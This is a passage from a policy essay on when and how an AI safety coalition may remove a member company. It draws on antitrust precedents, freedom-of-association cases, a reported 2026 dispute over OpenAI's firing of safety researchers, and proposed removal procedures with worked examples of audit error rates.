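No AI developer is publicly known to have lobbied against a binding rule of a coalition it belonged to. The nearest current example comes from Wiblin, a critic of Anthropic. *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* describes a draft federal bill that he says Anthropic had been quietly circulating. He says the bill would stop US states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents. The federal government could halt a model's training only by proving an imminent risk to a court, and each order would expire after 45 days.

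Even if Wiblin's account is right, the bill would not conflict with the White House Accord, which Anthropic signed. A company can hire the external auditor it promised and still argue that states should not require auditors. It may think a single national law would work better, or want to be able to drop the auditor later. The coalition can't tell which is true, but it can check whether the company has given the auditor the access it promised.

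A member that asks a government to override the coalition's rules poses a greater threat. For example, it might campaign for a privacy law that would make it illegal to show test records to outside auditors. If the law passed, every member would have to stop the audits. The other members would understandably feel betrayed, since they had paid for a system that one member was trying to abolish.

Expulsion would still be a poor response, because the company could keep lobbying from outside and would no longer have to accept audits. The other members can send the government their own evidence. They can also forbid a member to speak in the coalition's name, use confidential material in its campaign, or misstate its test results. They can punish any of those acts without objecting to the campaign itself.

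A coalition may reasonably ask for more loyalty from its officers than from its members. British ministers must usually defend the government's decisions in public or resign, but backbenchers in the governing party can vote against the government and often remain in the party. Similarly, a coalition could ask its chair to step down before campaigning against its code, while letting the chair's company remain a member.

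### When a conduct charge is a pretext

A coalition can use a real violation as a pretext for removing a member over its views. Benjamin Lay did interrupt Quaker services, but slaveholders could have used the interruptions as an excuse to remove him for opposing slavery. Proving that a member broke a rule therefore doesn't prove that the coalition removed it for that reason.

American courts have developed a test for mixed motives in the dismissal of public employees. In *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), an Ohio school board had decided not to renew the contract of a teacher, Fred Doyle. It cited both his call to a radio station about a staff dress code, which the Constitution might protect as speech, and obscene gestures he had made to students. The Supreme Court held that once Doyle had shown that the call was a motivating factor, the board could still win by proving that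 it would have made the same decision even without the call.

The equal-treatment test is similar, but it compares how the coalition treated members who did the same thing, instead of examining its motives. A coalition's motives are especially hard to establish because several companies vote and each may have its own reasons. How it treated other members is easier to find out if it keeps records.

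### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026. Dismissing employees is an imperfect comparison to expelling coalition members, because a company has trade secrets to protect from its staff and obligations to them under employment law. But the case is a detailed recent dispute over whether an AI organisation punished misconduct or opinions.

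All three had been outspoken. Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper, co-written by Wang, on the value of monitoring a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out while it works. Wang had also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so safety research could keep up. On 10 September Balesni posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*.

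The dismissals followed OpenAI's search for the source of a leak. On 1 September The Information had reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of the model's reasoning. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries The Wall Street Journal's account, security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of the three had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and METR had contracted him to help examine the logs of the Hugging Face attack. He denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

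In a statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders said an investigation had found that the three violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described, and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. OpenAI also told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. The company has not published the details.

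The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and each was told something different about the reason for the dismissal:

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation. He says the company told him verbally that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, without identifying any message.
- Balesni was working on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable. He says the company told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He says he had permission to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sharing it.
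- Wang says the company told her it was because she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had received access for recruiting work, had asked the IT department to remove it and had opened a sensitive message by accident, which she reported within minutes.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni add that policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time", which contradicts OpenAI's claim that its rules were clear. Balesni called the firing "pretextual". According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni believed the company had put its near-term interests ahead of safety.

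He later said part of him hoped the dismissals had resulted only from "a badly executed investigation" by tired and suspicious people after a difficult summer, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. If so, OpenAI could have believed the reasons it gave and still have dismissed the wrong people.

Several facts support the charge of pretext. All three say they never got a written explanation of what information they were accused of mishandling, and Korbak says he received nothing in writing at all. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with Wang's email access, which makes it harder to understand why it dismissed her. The company had faced a similar complaint before. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over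 Signal Chats*. He said he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

Other facts favour OpenAI. Sharing the researchers' views can't have been enough to get someone dismissed, since by the researchers' own count 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition for pacing. The company also had reason to worry about protecting its secrets. In October, federal agents arrested one of its engineers on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that OpenAI had begun moving engineers to security work in August. Anthropic, which promised METR broad access, likewise told its staff not to share model architectures, the internal designs that OpenAI's leak inquiry focused on.

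In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger Zvi noted that OpenAI's description could fit anything from a pretext for firing whistleblowers to misconduct that left the company no choice. He also accepted that an employer can have legal and ethical reasons to withhold the details.

No independent party is known to have settled the matter since. Twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on 29 October to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They set a deadline of 13 November, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, but no reply is publicly known.

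The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to limit outside oversight. On 16 November the company announced that staff from four outside organisations would work inside it as "embedded assessors", with less access than Sam Altman promised in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI said it expected to deepen the relationships over time. The limits are consistent with the researchers' fear, but a company worried only about leaks could also have set them.

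Under the compliance test, OpenAI could enforce confidentiality without punishing the researchers' views, because they could have campaigned for readable reasoning without revealing a secret. But the test works only if people can tell what the rules require. Korbak's job was to talk to outside investigators, and if nobody had told him which channels he could use, he could have broken a rule despite trying to follow it.

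The public can't yet apply the equal-treatment test because it doesn't know how OpenAI treated colleagues who did the same things. It would help to know whether an employee who favoured faster development had used disappearing messages with an outside contact and kept his job. Korbak says such messages are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley, so comparable cases may well exist. OpenAI could release an anonymous summary of them without revealing the messages' contents.

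### Where the tests fail

Both tests can miss a rule that the majority wrote to catch one dissenter. Suppose only one member of a coalition publishes its model weights for anyone to download. That member often criticises the others, and they respond by banning the publication of weights, which requires only the critic to change its practice. The ban passes the compliance test because the critic could obey it and go on criticising. It passes the equal-treatment test because the coalition would also expel any other member that published weights.

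The ban might still be a good safety rule, because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. A coalition could make its reasons easier to judge by publishing the evidence for a new rule, applying the rule only to later releases and giving the affected member time to adjust. If the majority had known about the danger for years and acted only after the member criticised the majority, outsiders would have good reason to be suspicious of its motives.

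Selective inspection can defeat the equal-treatment test as well. Suppose that every member makes a punishable mistake in 5% of its safety reports, and that the coalition checks four of a loyal member's reports each year but 40 of a critic's. The chance of finding at least one mistake is:

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19% for the loyal member

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87% for the critic

If a coalition inspects its critics more often than other members, it could punish every mistake it finds in the same way and still remove mostly critics. A comparison of how it treats members therefore has to include who was inspected, how often and why. A serious incident may justify inspecting a member more closely, but an interview that annoyed the coalition does not.

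If a coalition once forgave a popular member for hiding an accident, a strict reading of the equal-treatment test would require it to forgive every member who hid one afterwards. The coalition can avoid this by announcing a date from which it will enforce the rule, as long as it then enforces it against members it favors too.

### Four invented developers

The four developers in the table belong to a coalition in which most members consider AI very dangerous. Its rules require audits, a set of safety tests before each release and prompt reports of incidents. Members may criticise the rules in public.

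| Developer | Compliance test | Equal-treatment test | Best objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies the risk but passes every audit | It already meets every rule, so it should stay. | Members with the majority view stay when they pass their audits, so it should stay too. | It may do the minimum and overlook dangers that the audits do not cover. |
| Affirms the risk but hides an incident | Nothing in its view prevented it from reporting, so the coalition may remove it for concealment. | It shares the majority view. If the coalition would remove a sceptic for this, it must remove this developer. | Once outside, it may hide more incidents, and the others will lose access to its records. |
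| Refuses a test on principle and says so | It could run the test under protest or hold back the model. If it releases the model untested, the coalition may suspend it and then remove it. | Removal is fair only if a member that skipped the test to save money would also lose its place. | The test may be useless or dangerous, and an open refusal is more honest than running it carelessly. |
| Complies but campaigns against the code | It already meets every rule, so it should stay. | Members may campaign for a stricter code, so it may campaign for a weaker one. | It gains credibility from a code it is trying to abolish, and its campaign may succeed. |

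## What the law allows a coalition to do

A coalition can break the law even if its rules are fair and it applies them equally, because its members compete with the company they are removing. Google can decide by itself to stop sharing test results with xAI, but if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agree to stop, they may have organised a group boycott.

The chiropractors sued the American Medical Association under the Sherman Act. Under that law, US courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing among rivals, as automatically illegal ("per se"), whatever the companies hoped to achieve. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which requires the company that sues to show first that the agreement harmed competition and not just the company itself. The defendants can then point to a benefit for competition, and the company can reply that a less restrictive rule would have achieved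 it. An expelled member is much more likely to win under the per se rule.

### Boycott cases in the US Supreme Court

In the early 1940s, more than 1,200 newspapers belonged to the Associated Press (AP), a cooperative news agency. Its bylaws barred members from selling news to outsiders and let each member obstruct a local rival that wanted to join. The board could admit a newspaper for free if it didn't compete with any member. If a member objected to a competitor, the applicant had to win a vote of the whole membership and pay 10% of the regular fees AP had collected from the applicant's local rivals since 1900, according to the court opinion on Justia.

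The Supreme Court held in *Associated Press v. United States* (1945) that these bylaws were illegal on their face. The publishers argued that owners may choose their associates and the buyers of their property. The Court replied that businesses may not combine to make it harder for competitors to buy or sell. It did not matter that other agencies sold news or that some newspapers managed without AP. In its decree, which the U.S. Department of Justice has published, the trial court objected to members considering how admission would affect an applicant's ability to compete with them.

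*Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) concerned the withdrawal of a service that a company already had. Harold Silver ran two securities firms in Dallas that relied on private telephone lines to members of the Exchange. In February 1959 the Exchange ordered those members to disconnect him. He telephoned, wrote and travelled to New York to find out why, but officials told him it was their policy not to give reasons. According to the opinion on Justia, he claimed one of his firms soon stopped operating as a result.

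The Court said that in an ordinary industry, cutting off Silver's lines would have been illegal per se. Congress had required stock exchanges to discipline their members and regulate their dealings with outsiders. That duty could have justified some actions of this kind, but the Exchange had exceeded its authority by refusing Silver notice and a hearing.

An AI coalition could not use even this limited defence, because no statute requires it to discipline developers. FINRA, the model for the planned Standards Authority, does have a basis in federal law. Andrew Tuch, a law professor quoted by Le360, points out that the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve FINRA's rules.

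The leading case on expulsion is *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). Northwest was a buying cooperative of about 100 office supply retailers. Pacific had belonged for 20 years when the other members expelled it in 1978 without notice, a hearing or an explanation. Northwest later said that Pacific had broken the bylaws by not reporting a change of ownership. Pacific called this a pretext, saying the members knew about the new owners and were punishing it for running its own wholesale business.

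The Court refused to presume that the expulsion was illegal, because buying cooperatives help small shops compete and need rules to work. It said courts should presume harm only if the cooperative has market power or exclusive access to something that companies need to compete effectively. Market power is the ability to raise prices or exclude rivals without losing much business.

Pacific had shown neither. It could still buy from Northwest at the members' price and had lost only a yearly rebate, worth about $10,000 in 1978. But the Court added in a footnote that a judge might infer an intent to suppress competition if the expulsion had little to do with the cooperative's legitimate purposes.

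*Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988) dealt with a biased vote. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many American states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 its members were due to vote on whether to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings, as an alternative to steel. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, joined other steel companies in signing up 230 new members and paying for them to attend. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

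The Court held Allied liable even though it had not broken the association's rules. The Court wrote that private safety standards can help competition if they are based on expert judgement and the procedure keeps members with a commercial interest from biasing the result. If a board of rival developers voted on whether a company's safety method was adequate, the company could cite this case against them.

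Membership in an association can be useful without being necessary. Kjersti Flaa, a Norwegian journalist, sued the Hollywood Foreign Press Association, which then ran the Golden Globe awards, because it would not admit her. A federal appeals court rejected her claim in 2022. The court noted, in a passage excerpted in Go Syfert's *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), that AP was a large organisation that had explicitly excluded competitors and forbidden its members to deal with outsiders.

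### Open participation in European standard-setting

The EU treaties also forbid agreements that restrict competition. In 2023 the European Commission issued guidelines on "horizontal" cooperation, meaning cooperation between competitors. They say that an agreement to set a standard will normally be lawful if it meets four conditions:

- All competitors in the markets that the standard affects can take part in setting it.
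- The procedure for adopting it is transparent.
- Nobody has to comply with it.
- Anyone can get access to it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

A standards body that fails one of these conditions may still be acting lawfully, but the Commission will examine its effects on competition. The guidelines accept that a small group may sometimes work faster, as long as other competitors can take part in the main stages. They are much stricter about an association that sets a standard and then presses others to sell only products that meet it.

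A safety coalition would struggle to meet the condition that compliance be voluntary, because a safety rule that binds no one is of little use. It could more easily keep participation open, by separating membership from the drafting of standards. An expelled company would lose the coalition's endorsement and its vote on the budget, but its engineers could still read drafts, attend technical meetings and object to rules that would affect its models.

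### What AI developers need in order to compete

No AI coalition yet offers anything that developers clearly need to compete. In August 2026 Meta and xAI were both building advanced models, though the Frontier Model Forum's homepage listed neither company. Membership in a coalition could quickly become necessary if customers or governments began to rely on its decisions.

Certification is the most likely example. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a company complained that the American Gas Association had refused its burner a seal of approval after unfair tests, and that gas suppliers would not provide gas for burners without the seal. The Supreme Court let the lawsuit proceed. An expelled AI developer could make a similar complaint if hospitals and insurers accepted only audits accredited by the Standards Authority and the auditors turned it away. The Authority could avoid the problem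 by letting non-members buy the same audit at the same price.

Threat information is a closer parallel to the news that AP withheld. A small developer may depend on others to warn it of jailbreaks and attackers, many of which a large developer could find itself. The *Associated Press* decision suggests that withholding a benefit can be illegal even if the benefit is not indispensable, at least where members agree not to share it with outsiders. A coalition could reduce the legal risk by still sending urgent warnings to expelled companies, perhaps for a fee, much as Northwest kept selling supplies to Pacific.

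A safety programme may also give its participants access to a model that others can't use. *The “Safety” Cartel*, by aicentral, discusses Project Glasswing, Anthropic's consortium for finding security flaws in important infrastructure. Its members got exclusive access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Anthropic can choose its partners more freely than a group of competitors can. But if several leading developers pooled their unreleased models for security work and shut one rival out, the rival could argue that this had made its products less secure.

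The outcome also depends on who has been expelled. Google would struggle to prove that losing a seat at the Forum had kept it from competing, because it has its own chips, data centres and security researchers. A start-up could prove this more easily. A coalition of three or four leading developers might well have market power if a judge defined the market as frontier models rather than AI software in general.

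### How courts would judge a safety justification

American courts give safety less weight in these cases than a coalition might expect. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had barred its members from discussing fees with clients who had not yet chosen an engineer. It argued that competing on price would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument, because the Sherman Act does not let an industry decide that competition itself is bad for the public.

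An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought this decision arguably barred courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. The federal appeals court in the chiropractors' case did let the American Medical Association raise a patient-care defence, but only under strict conditions that it failed to meet. A coalition would therefore do better to show how its rule helps the market. For example, it could argue that buyers cannot inspect a model's safety themselves and that a reliable audit lets them compare developers.

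A company can also use a safety claim to harm a competitor. In the early 1970s, an official of a company that made safety devices for boilers helped obtain a letter from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers suggesting that a rival's device was unsafe. He was vice-chairman of the committee responsible for that part of the society's safety code, and his company's sales staff used the letter to discourage customers from buying the device. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society liable, although it had gained nothing from the scheme. An AI coalition could similarly be liable if a volunteer from one developer misused the coalition's name to declare another developer's model dangerous.

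A coalition that expelled a company for refusing an audit would have a fairly strong defence. Without the audit, the coalition cannot tell customers or other members whether the company follows the rules, so expelling the company serves the purpose that justifies the coalition. In the *Northwest* case, the Supreme Court likewise accepted that requiring members to report changes of ownership might help a cooperative check whether they could pay their debts.

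Expelling a company that passes its audits but calls the danger overblown would be harder to defend. Its opinion doesn't make the audits less reliable, so expelling the company would do little for buyers. If the company had also accused the other members of forming a cartel, a judge might infer that they wanted to punish a troublesome competitor. Even so, antitrust law protects competition rather than free speech, so a coalition that has no market power and controls nothing its rivals need could probably still expel a member for its opinions without breaking the Sherman Act.

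But a rule about conduct may itself be illegal. Suppose five developers agree not to release a new model for six months and expel one that releases early. The expelled company broke a rule, but the rule limited what competitors could sell, and the expulsion enforced that limit. A requirement to test each model before release would carry less legal risk, because it would delay only the models that had not passed and each company would still choose its own release dates.

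### The 2026 dispute over an antitrust waiver

In his September 2026 essay calling for slower development, Dario Amodei wrote that the US government would have to grant "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The next day, Aidan Gomez made his cartel accusation in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*

Gomez compared the leading laboratories' plans to the American system of credit ratings. In 1975 regulators recognised three rating agencies for use in their financial rules but, he wrote, never published criteria for others to qualify. There were still only three agencies 25 years later, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. The same problem applies to expulsion, because a company can't defend its membership if nobody has written down the conditions for keeping it.

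The charge applies better to an agreement to slow down than to joint testing or an exchange of warnings. Gomez has a commercial interest, since rules written by the largest laboratories could burden Cohere. But he did not object to every joint commitment, and two months later Cohere signed the Paris call alongside Anthropic and OpenAI. China Daily, a state newspaper quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, also objected that a safety framework without China was "not quite global".

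OpenAI did not think it needed an antitrust exemption. Its head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Sam Altman wrote that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department both enforce competition law. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said in September that, in his personal opinion, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He added that such companies were seeking barriers to protect them from challengers. In October, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, reported that he had opened an investigation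 into several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices.

Stanley Woodward, the senior Justice Department official in charge of antitrust, was more welcoming. He offered to meet with any laboratory that had a concern but said none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. Both accounts could be true, since Woodward was speaking only about his own office at one point in September.

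In 2014 the two agencies issued a joint statement saying that companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law, and Woodward was considering whether to update it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* argues that the statement is a useful model for exchanging reports of vulnerabilities and incidents, but not for agreements about release dates or the pace of development. The statement would therefore support the Forum's threat exchange, but it would not settle whether members could cut a company off from the exchange.

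Companies also lack general guidance on working with competitors, because the agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines in December 2024. They were still preparing a replacement in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and no final version is known. Most of the experts the Chamber consulted in November opposed an exemption, but several wanted new guidance or quick answers for companies that ask about a specific plan. The Justice Department's position could also change, because President Trump has nominated a new head of its Antitrust Division. He chose Adam Candeub in July, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

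Guidance would not protect a coalition completely, because it only describes what the antitrust agencies plan to do. State governments and private companies can still sue, and a private plaintiff who wins can recover three times its losses. Trump's signature on the White House Accord does not change this, since only Congress can create an exemption from the Sherman Act.

Four subscribers to AI services have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google over an alleged plan to slow their work jointly. According to Financial Express' *AI antitrust lawsuit*, the subscribers accept that each company may slow its own work but say that an agreement to do so would give customers less for their money. No court is known to have ruled on the claim. The claim is about a slowdown, but it is relevant to expulsion because a joint limit needs some way to punish a company that exceeds it.

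The Justice Department has also given companies a reason to follow the Accord whether or not they belong to it. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) describes a 3 December memo that cited the Accord and told companies to have rigorous internal controls. Prosecutors might therefore expect such controls even from an expelled signatory, whose promise to the other members has ended.

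### The freedom to choose one's associates

Freedom of association includes some freedom to keep people out. The European Court of Human Rights considered the limits of that freedom in *ASLEF v. United Kingdom* (2007). ASLEF, a British train drivers' union, expelled a driver, Jay Lee, in 2002 because he belonged to the British National Party, a far-right party whose views conflicted with the union's aims. The union had also received reports that he had harassed anti-fascist campaigners.

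British law at the time let a union expel a member for conduct, but membership of a political party did not count as conduct. An employment tribunal found that ASLEF had expelled Lee mainly for belonging to the party, so the union had to take him back. The European Court ruled that this requirement violated ASLEF's own freedom of association. It reasoned that unions often have political aims and that their members should be free to decide whom to associate with. Expulsion had also done Lee little harm, because he kept his job and the union still negotiated pay and conditions for drivers like him.

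While the case was under way, Parliament amended the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992. From 2004 a union could expel someone for what they did as a member of a political party, such as campaigning, but still not for membership alone. After the ruling, Parliament changed the law again. A union may now expel someone for belonging to a party if that membership conflicts with the union's rules or published aims. The union must act fairly, and the expulsion must not deprive the person of their livelihood or cause other exceptional hardship.

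AI coalitions could borrow the distinction in the 2004 version, but it would protect too little speech. That version allowed a union to expel a member for campaigning, so a coalition that adopted the same rule could expel a company for arguing publicly against the coalition's rules.

The ASLEF ruling gives limited support to a trade body with market power. The Court said that governments must protect people from unions that abuse a dominant position, for instance by applying arbitrary rules or causing exceptional hardship. If a developer could not sell its models to hospitals without a coalition's certificate, expulsion would threaten its business, whereas Lee's expulsion did not threaten his job. A campaign group, which exists to express an opinion, has a much better claim to the same freedom as ASLEF.

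American constitutional law makes a similar distinction. In *Boy Scouts of America v. Dale* (2000), the Supreme Court let the Scouts exclude a gay assistant scoutmaster because his presence would interfere with the message they wanted to express. The Court had not given the same freedom to the newspaper publishers in the earlier AP case, who wanted to choose their associates for commercial advantage. A standards body made up of competing companies looks more like the publishers.

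### Exclusion by government order

In May 2019 the US government restricted American companies from supplying technology to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Several technical bodies responded by limiting Huawei's role. The Wi-Fi Alliance temporarily restricted its participation, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society that also publishes standards, stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers. The IEEE reversed its decision within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. In 2020 the department confirmed that American companies could share certain technology with Huawei in order to set standards.

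The Huawei case is poor evidence about why industry groups expel members, because these bodies were not punishing the company for breaking their rules or for its opinions. It does show that a coalition can lose control over its membership, and that uncertainty about a government order can lead it to exclude a company more widely than the order requires. An AI coalition with Chinese members could face the same problem. If it removes a member because of a government order, it should record the removal as a legal restriction, so that outsiders don't mistake it for a finding that the company was unsafe.

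### The closure of the advertisers' alliance

A lawsuit can end a coalition before a court has decided whether it broke the law. The World Federation of Advertisers set up the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) in 2019 to help companies keep their advertisements away from harmful content online. In August 2024 Elon Musk's X sued the federation and several advertisers, claiming they had used GARM to organise a boycott after Musk bought the platform, then called Twitter. The federation denied breaking the law but closed GARM within days, saying the allegations had drained its resources.

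A federal judge in Texas dismissed X's suit in March 2026 because the company had not shown the kind of harm that antitrust law covers. By then GARM had been closed for more than 18 months. An AI coalition backed by Google or Microsoft could afford a much longer defence, but the developers it might expel, including one that Musk owns, also have money for lawyers.

The FTC has taken a view of advertising boycotts similar to X's. In 2025 it allowed the advertising group Omnicom to buy its rival Interpublic only if the merged company promised not to join agreements that withheld advertising from publishers because of their political opinions. If an AI coalition expelled a company for its position on regulation, the FTC under its present leadership might well examine the expulsion, even if a court later found it lawful.

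## A fair procedure for removing a member

A coalition that expels a company may have to defend the decision to a court or the FTC, so it needs a record of what the company did and how the members judged it. A fair procedure also makes members less likely to expel an innocent company, keep a dangerous one, or punish a company for its opinions by calling them misconduct.

No AI coalition is known to have published a removal procedure. The closest precedents are the bylaws of technology consortia, where competing companies write shared specifications, and the disciplinary system of FINRA, the US brokerage regulator.

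### How existing bodies remove members

TM Forum (2023) is a trade body for telecoms and software companies, in the same US tax category as the Frontier Model Forum. MEF Forum (2024) develops standards for network services. The prpl Foundation, whose *Bylaws and Antitrust Policy* (2026) is the third set of rules, produces open-source software for equipment such as home routers.

| Body | Main grounds, apart from unpaid fees | Chance to reply | Vote to expel |
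|---|---|---|---|
| TM Forum | Breaking its rules, injuring it or its reputation, breaking the law, or being under government sanctions | 30 days to reply in writing | Two-thirds of all trustees entitled to vote, but a simple majority on the last two grounds |
| MEF Forum | Breaking its rules, or conduct "seriously detrimental" to its purposes and goals | At least 30 days' notice, then an oral or written hearing | Majority of the board |
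| prpl Foundation | Breaking membership obligations, wilful misconduct, material harm to its interests, or conduct contrary to its purposes or its "business or industry goals" | At least 30 days' notice, then a written hearing or an oral one with a lawyer | Two-thirds of the directors taking part |

FINRA works more like a court. Federal law requires it to bring specific charges, let the accused firm defend itself and keep a record. If it imposes a penalty, it must state what the firm did, which rule this broke and the reason for the penalty. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, notes that FINRA has the functional equivalent of administrative law judges, who hear cases inside US government agencies. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and finally to a federal court.

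### The rule, the complaint and the notice

A written rule stops members from inventing an offence after the event, but it protects dissenters only if it names specific acts. The prpl Foundation's clause on "business or industry goals" covers conduct outside the group as well as inside it, so the board could use it against a member that lobbied for a law the others disliked. TM Forum lists injury to reputation as a ground for removal, which could cover a chief executive who called the group's warnings exaggerated. An AI coalition could add a sentence saying that opinions about risk, and campaigns for or against a rule, are never grounds for removal.

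The wording also has to create a duty that a company can break. In the White House Accord, the signatories say they "believe each company should implement" the four layers of controls. Government lawyers would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody could prove a breach of them, according to a former official of the US committee that reviews foreign investment in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The deadlines the signatories accepted in December avoid that problem.

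Anyone should be able to complain, including employees, auditors and victims, so that members can't ignore a friend's breach. Each complaint should state which rule was allegedly broken, by what act and on what date. An official with no ties to any member should reject complaints that cite only the member's opinions. At MEF Forum, a single officer can start a case over detrimental conduct, but two-thirds of the entire board must approve a notice over unpaid dues. The vaguest charge is therefore easier to bring than one that financial records could settle.

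Notice lets a company answer the actual charge, a chance the New York Stock Exchange denied Harold Silver. Thirty days' notice is reasonable for a missed audit but far too long if a company's AI agents are attacking other systems. TM Forum's secretary can suspend a member while its case is pending. The prpl Foundation can suspend a member immediately by a two-thirds vote, but on the same broad grounds as for expulsion. An AI coalition could limit emergency suspension to ongoing dangers and have it lapse after 14 days unless an independent panel renewed it. Members could then act quickly against a careless company but could not use emergency suspension to punish dissent.

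### Establishing the facts

The investigator should be neither the complainant nor the judge, because people tend to defend a charge they have already made. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) also proposes separating enforcement staff from the technical staff who design safety tests. An investigator who had written a test might be slow to accept that it was faulty. To keep opinions out of the inquiry, the coalition could give the investigator the rule and the company's records, but not the company's public statements unless one was alleged to be false.

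Even a good audit can mislead. Suppose that a coalition could audit 100 companies and that ten were in serious breach. The audit catches 80% of serious breaches, so it flags eight of those ten. It also wrongly flags 10% of the other 90 companies, which is nine. The chance that a flagged company is really in breach is:

8 ÷ (8 + 9) ≈ 47%

A flag justifies an inquiry but not removal, because more than half the flagged companies are innocent. This happens even though the audit is right about most companies, because innocent companies far outnumber guilty ones.

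If a second audit of the 17 flagged companies were as accurate as the first and its errors were unrelated, it would flag on average about 6.4 of the guilty companies and 0.9 of the innocent ones. A company flagged twice would then have about an 88% chance of being in breach. But requiring both audits to flag a company would catch only 64% of serious breaches, and a second auditor who relied on the same faulty logs would add little.

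A real coalition won't know these error rates. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, argue that the science of assessing frontier models is not settled, that the uncertainty in test results goes unreported, and that models change after they are tested. They would certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single model's score. Their advice is a reason to expel members for failures of process, such as switching off monitoring, rather than for bad results on disputed tests.

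The coalition also has to decide how much proof to require. FINRA uses the ordinary civil standard, which requires only that a charge be more likely true than not. A single flag in the example falls just short of that standard. American courts require "clear and convincing" evidence for some more serious decisions, such as permanently ending a parent's rights over a child. A coalition could order an extra audit on reasonable suspicion, suspend a company on the civil standard, and require clear and convincing evidence to expel one.

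A high standard of proof can keep dangerous members in the coalition. This does little harm to the public as long as the coalition can inspect those members while it waits for better evidence, since expelling them would not stop them from building models.

### The hearing

A hearing can correct a false impression from the records. For example, a company that missed a required test might show that running it would have been dangerous. TM Forum promises only a chance to reply in writing, which may be enough for a missed deadline. An oral hearing is better when the case depends on what a manager knew, because the panel can question the manager and the engineers who warned of the problem.

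The chair should stop questions about the company's opinions unless they bear on the charge. If the company claims it skipped a test by accident, for example, an executive's opinion that the test was useless could be relevant, but his view on whether AI will cause human extinction would not be.

An accused AI developer may have to show how its models work to prove its innocence. If its judges are its competitors, it must then either reveal trade secrets to them or leave out part of its defence.

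### Who should judge

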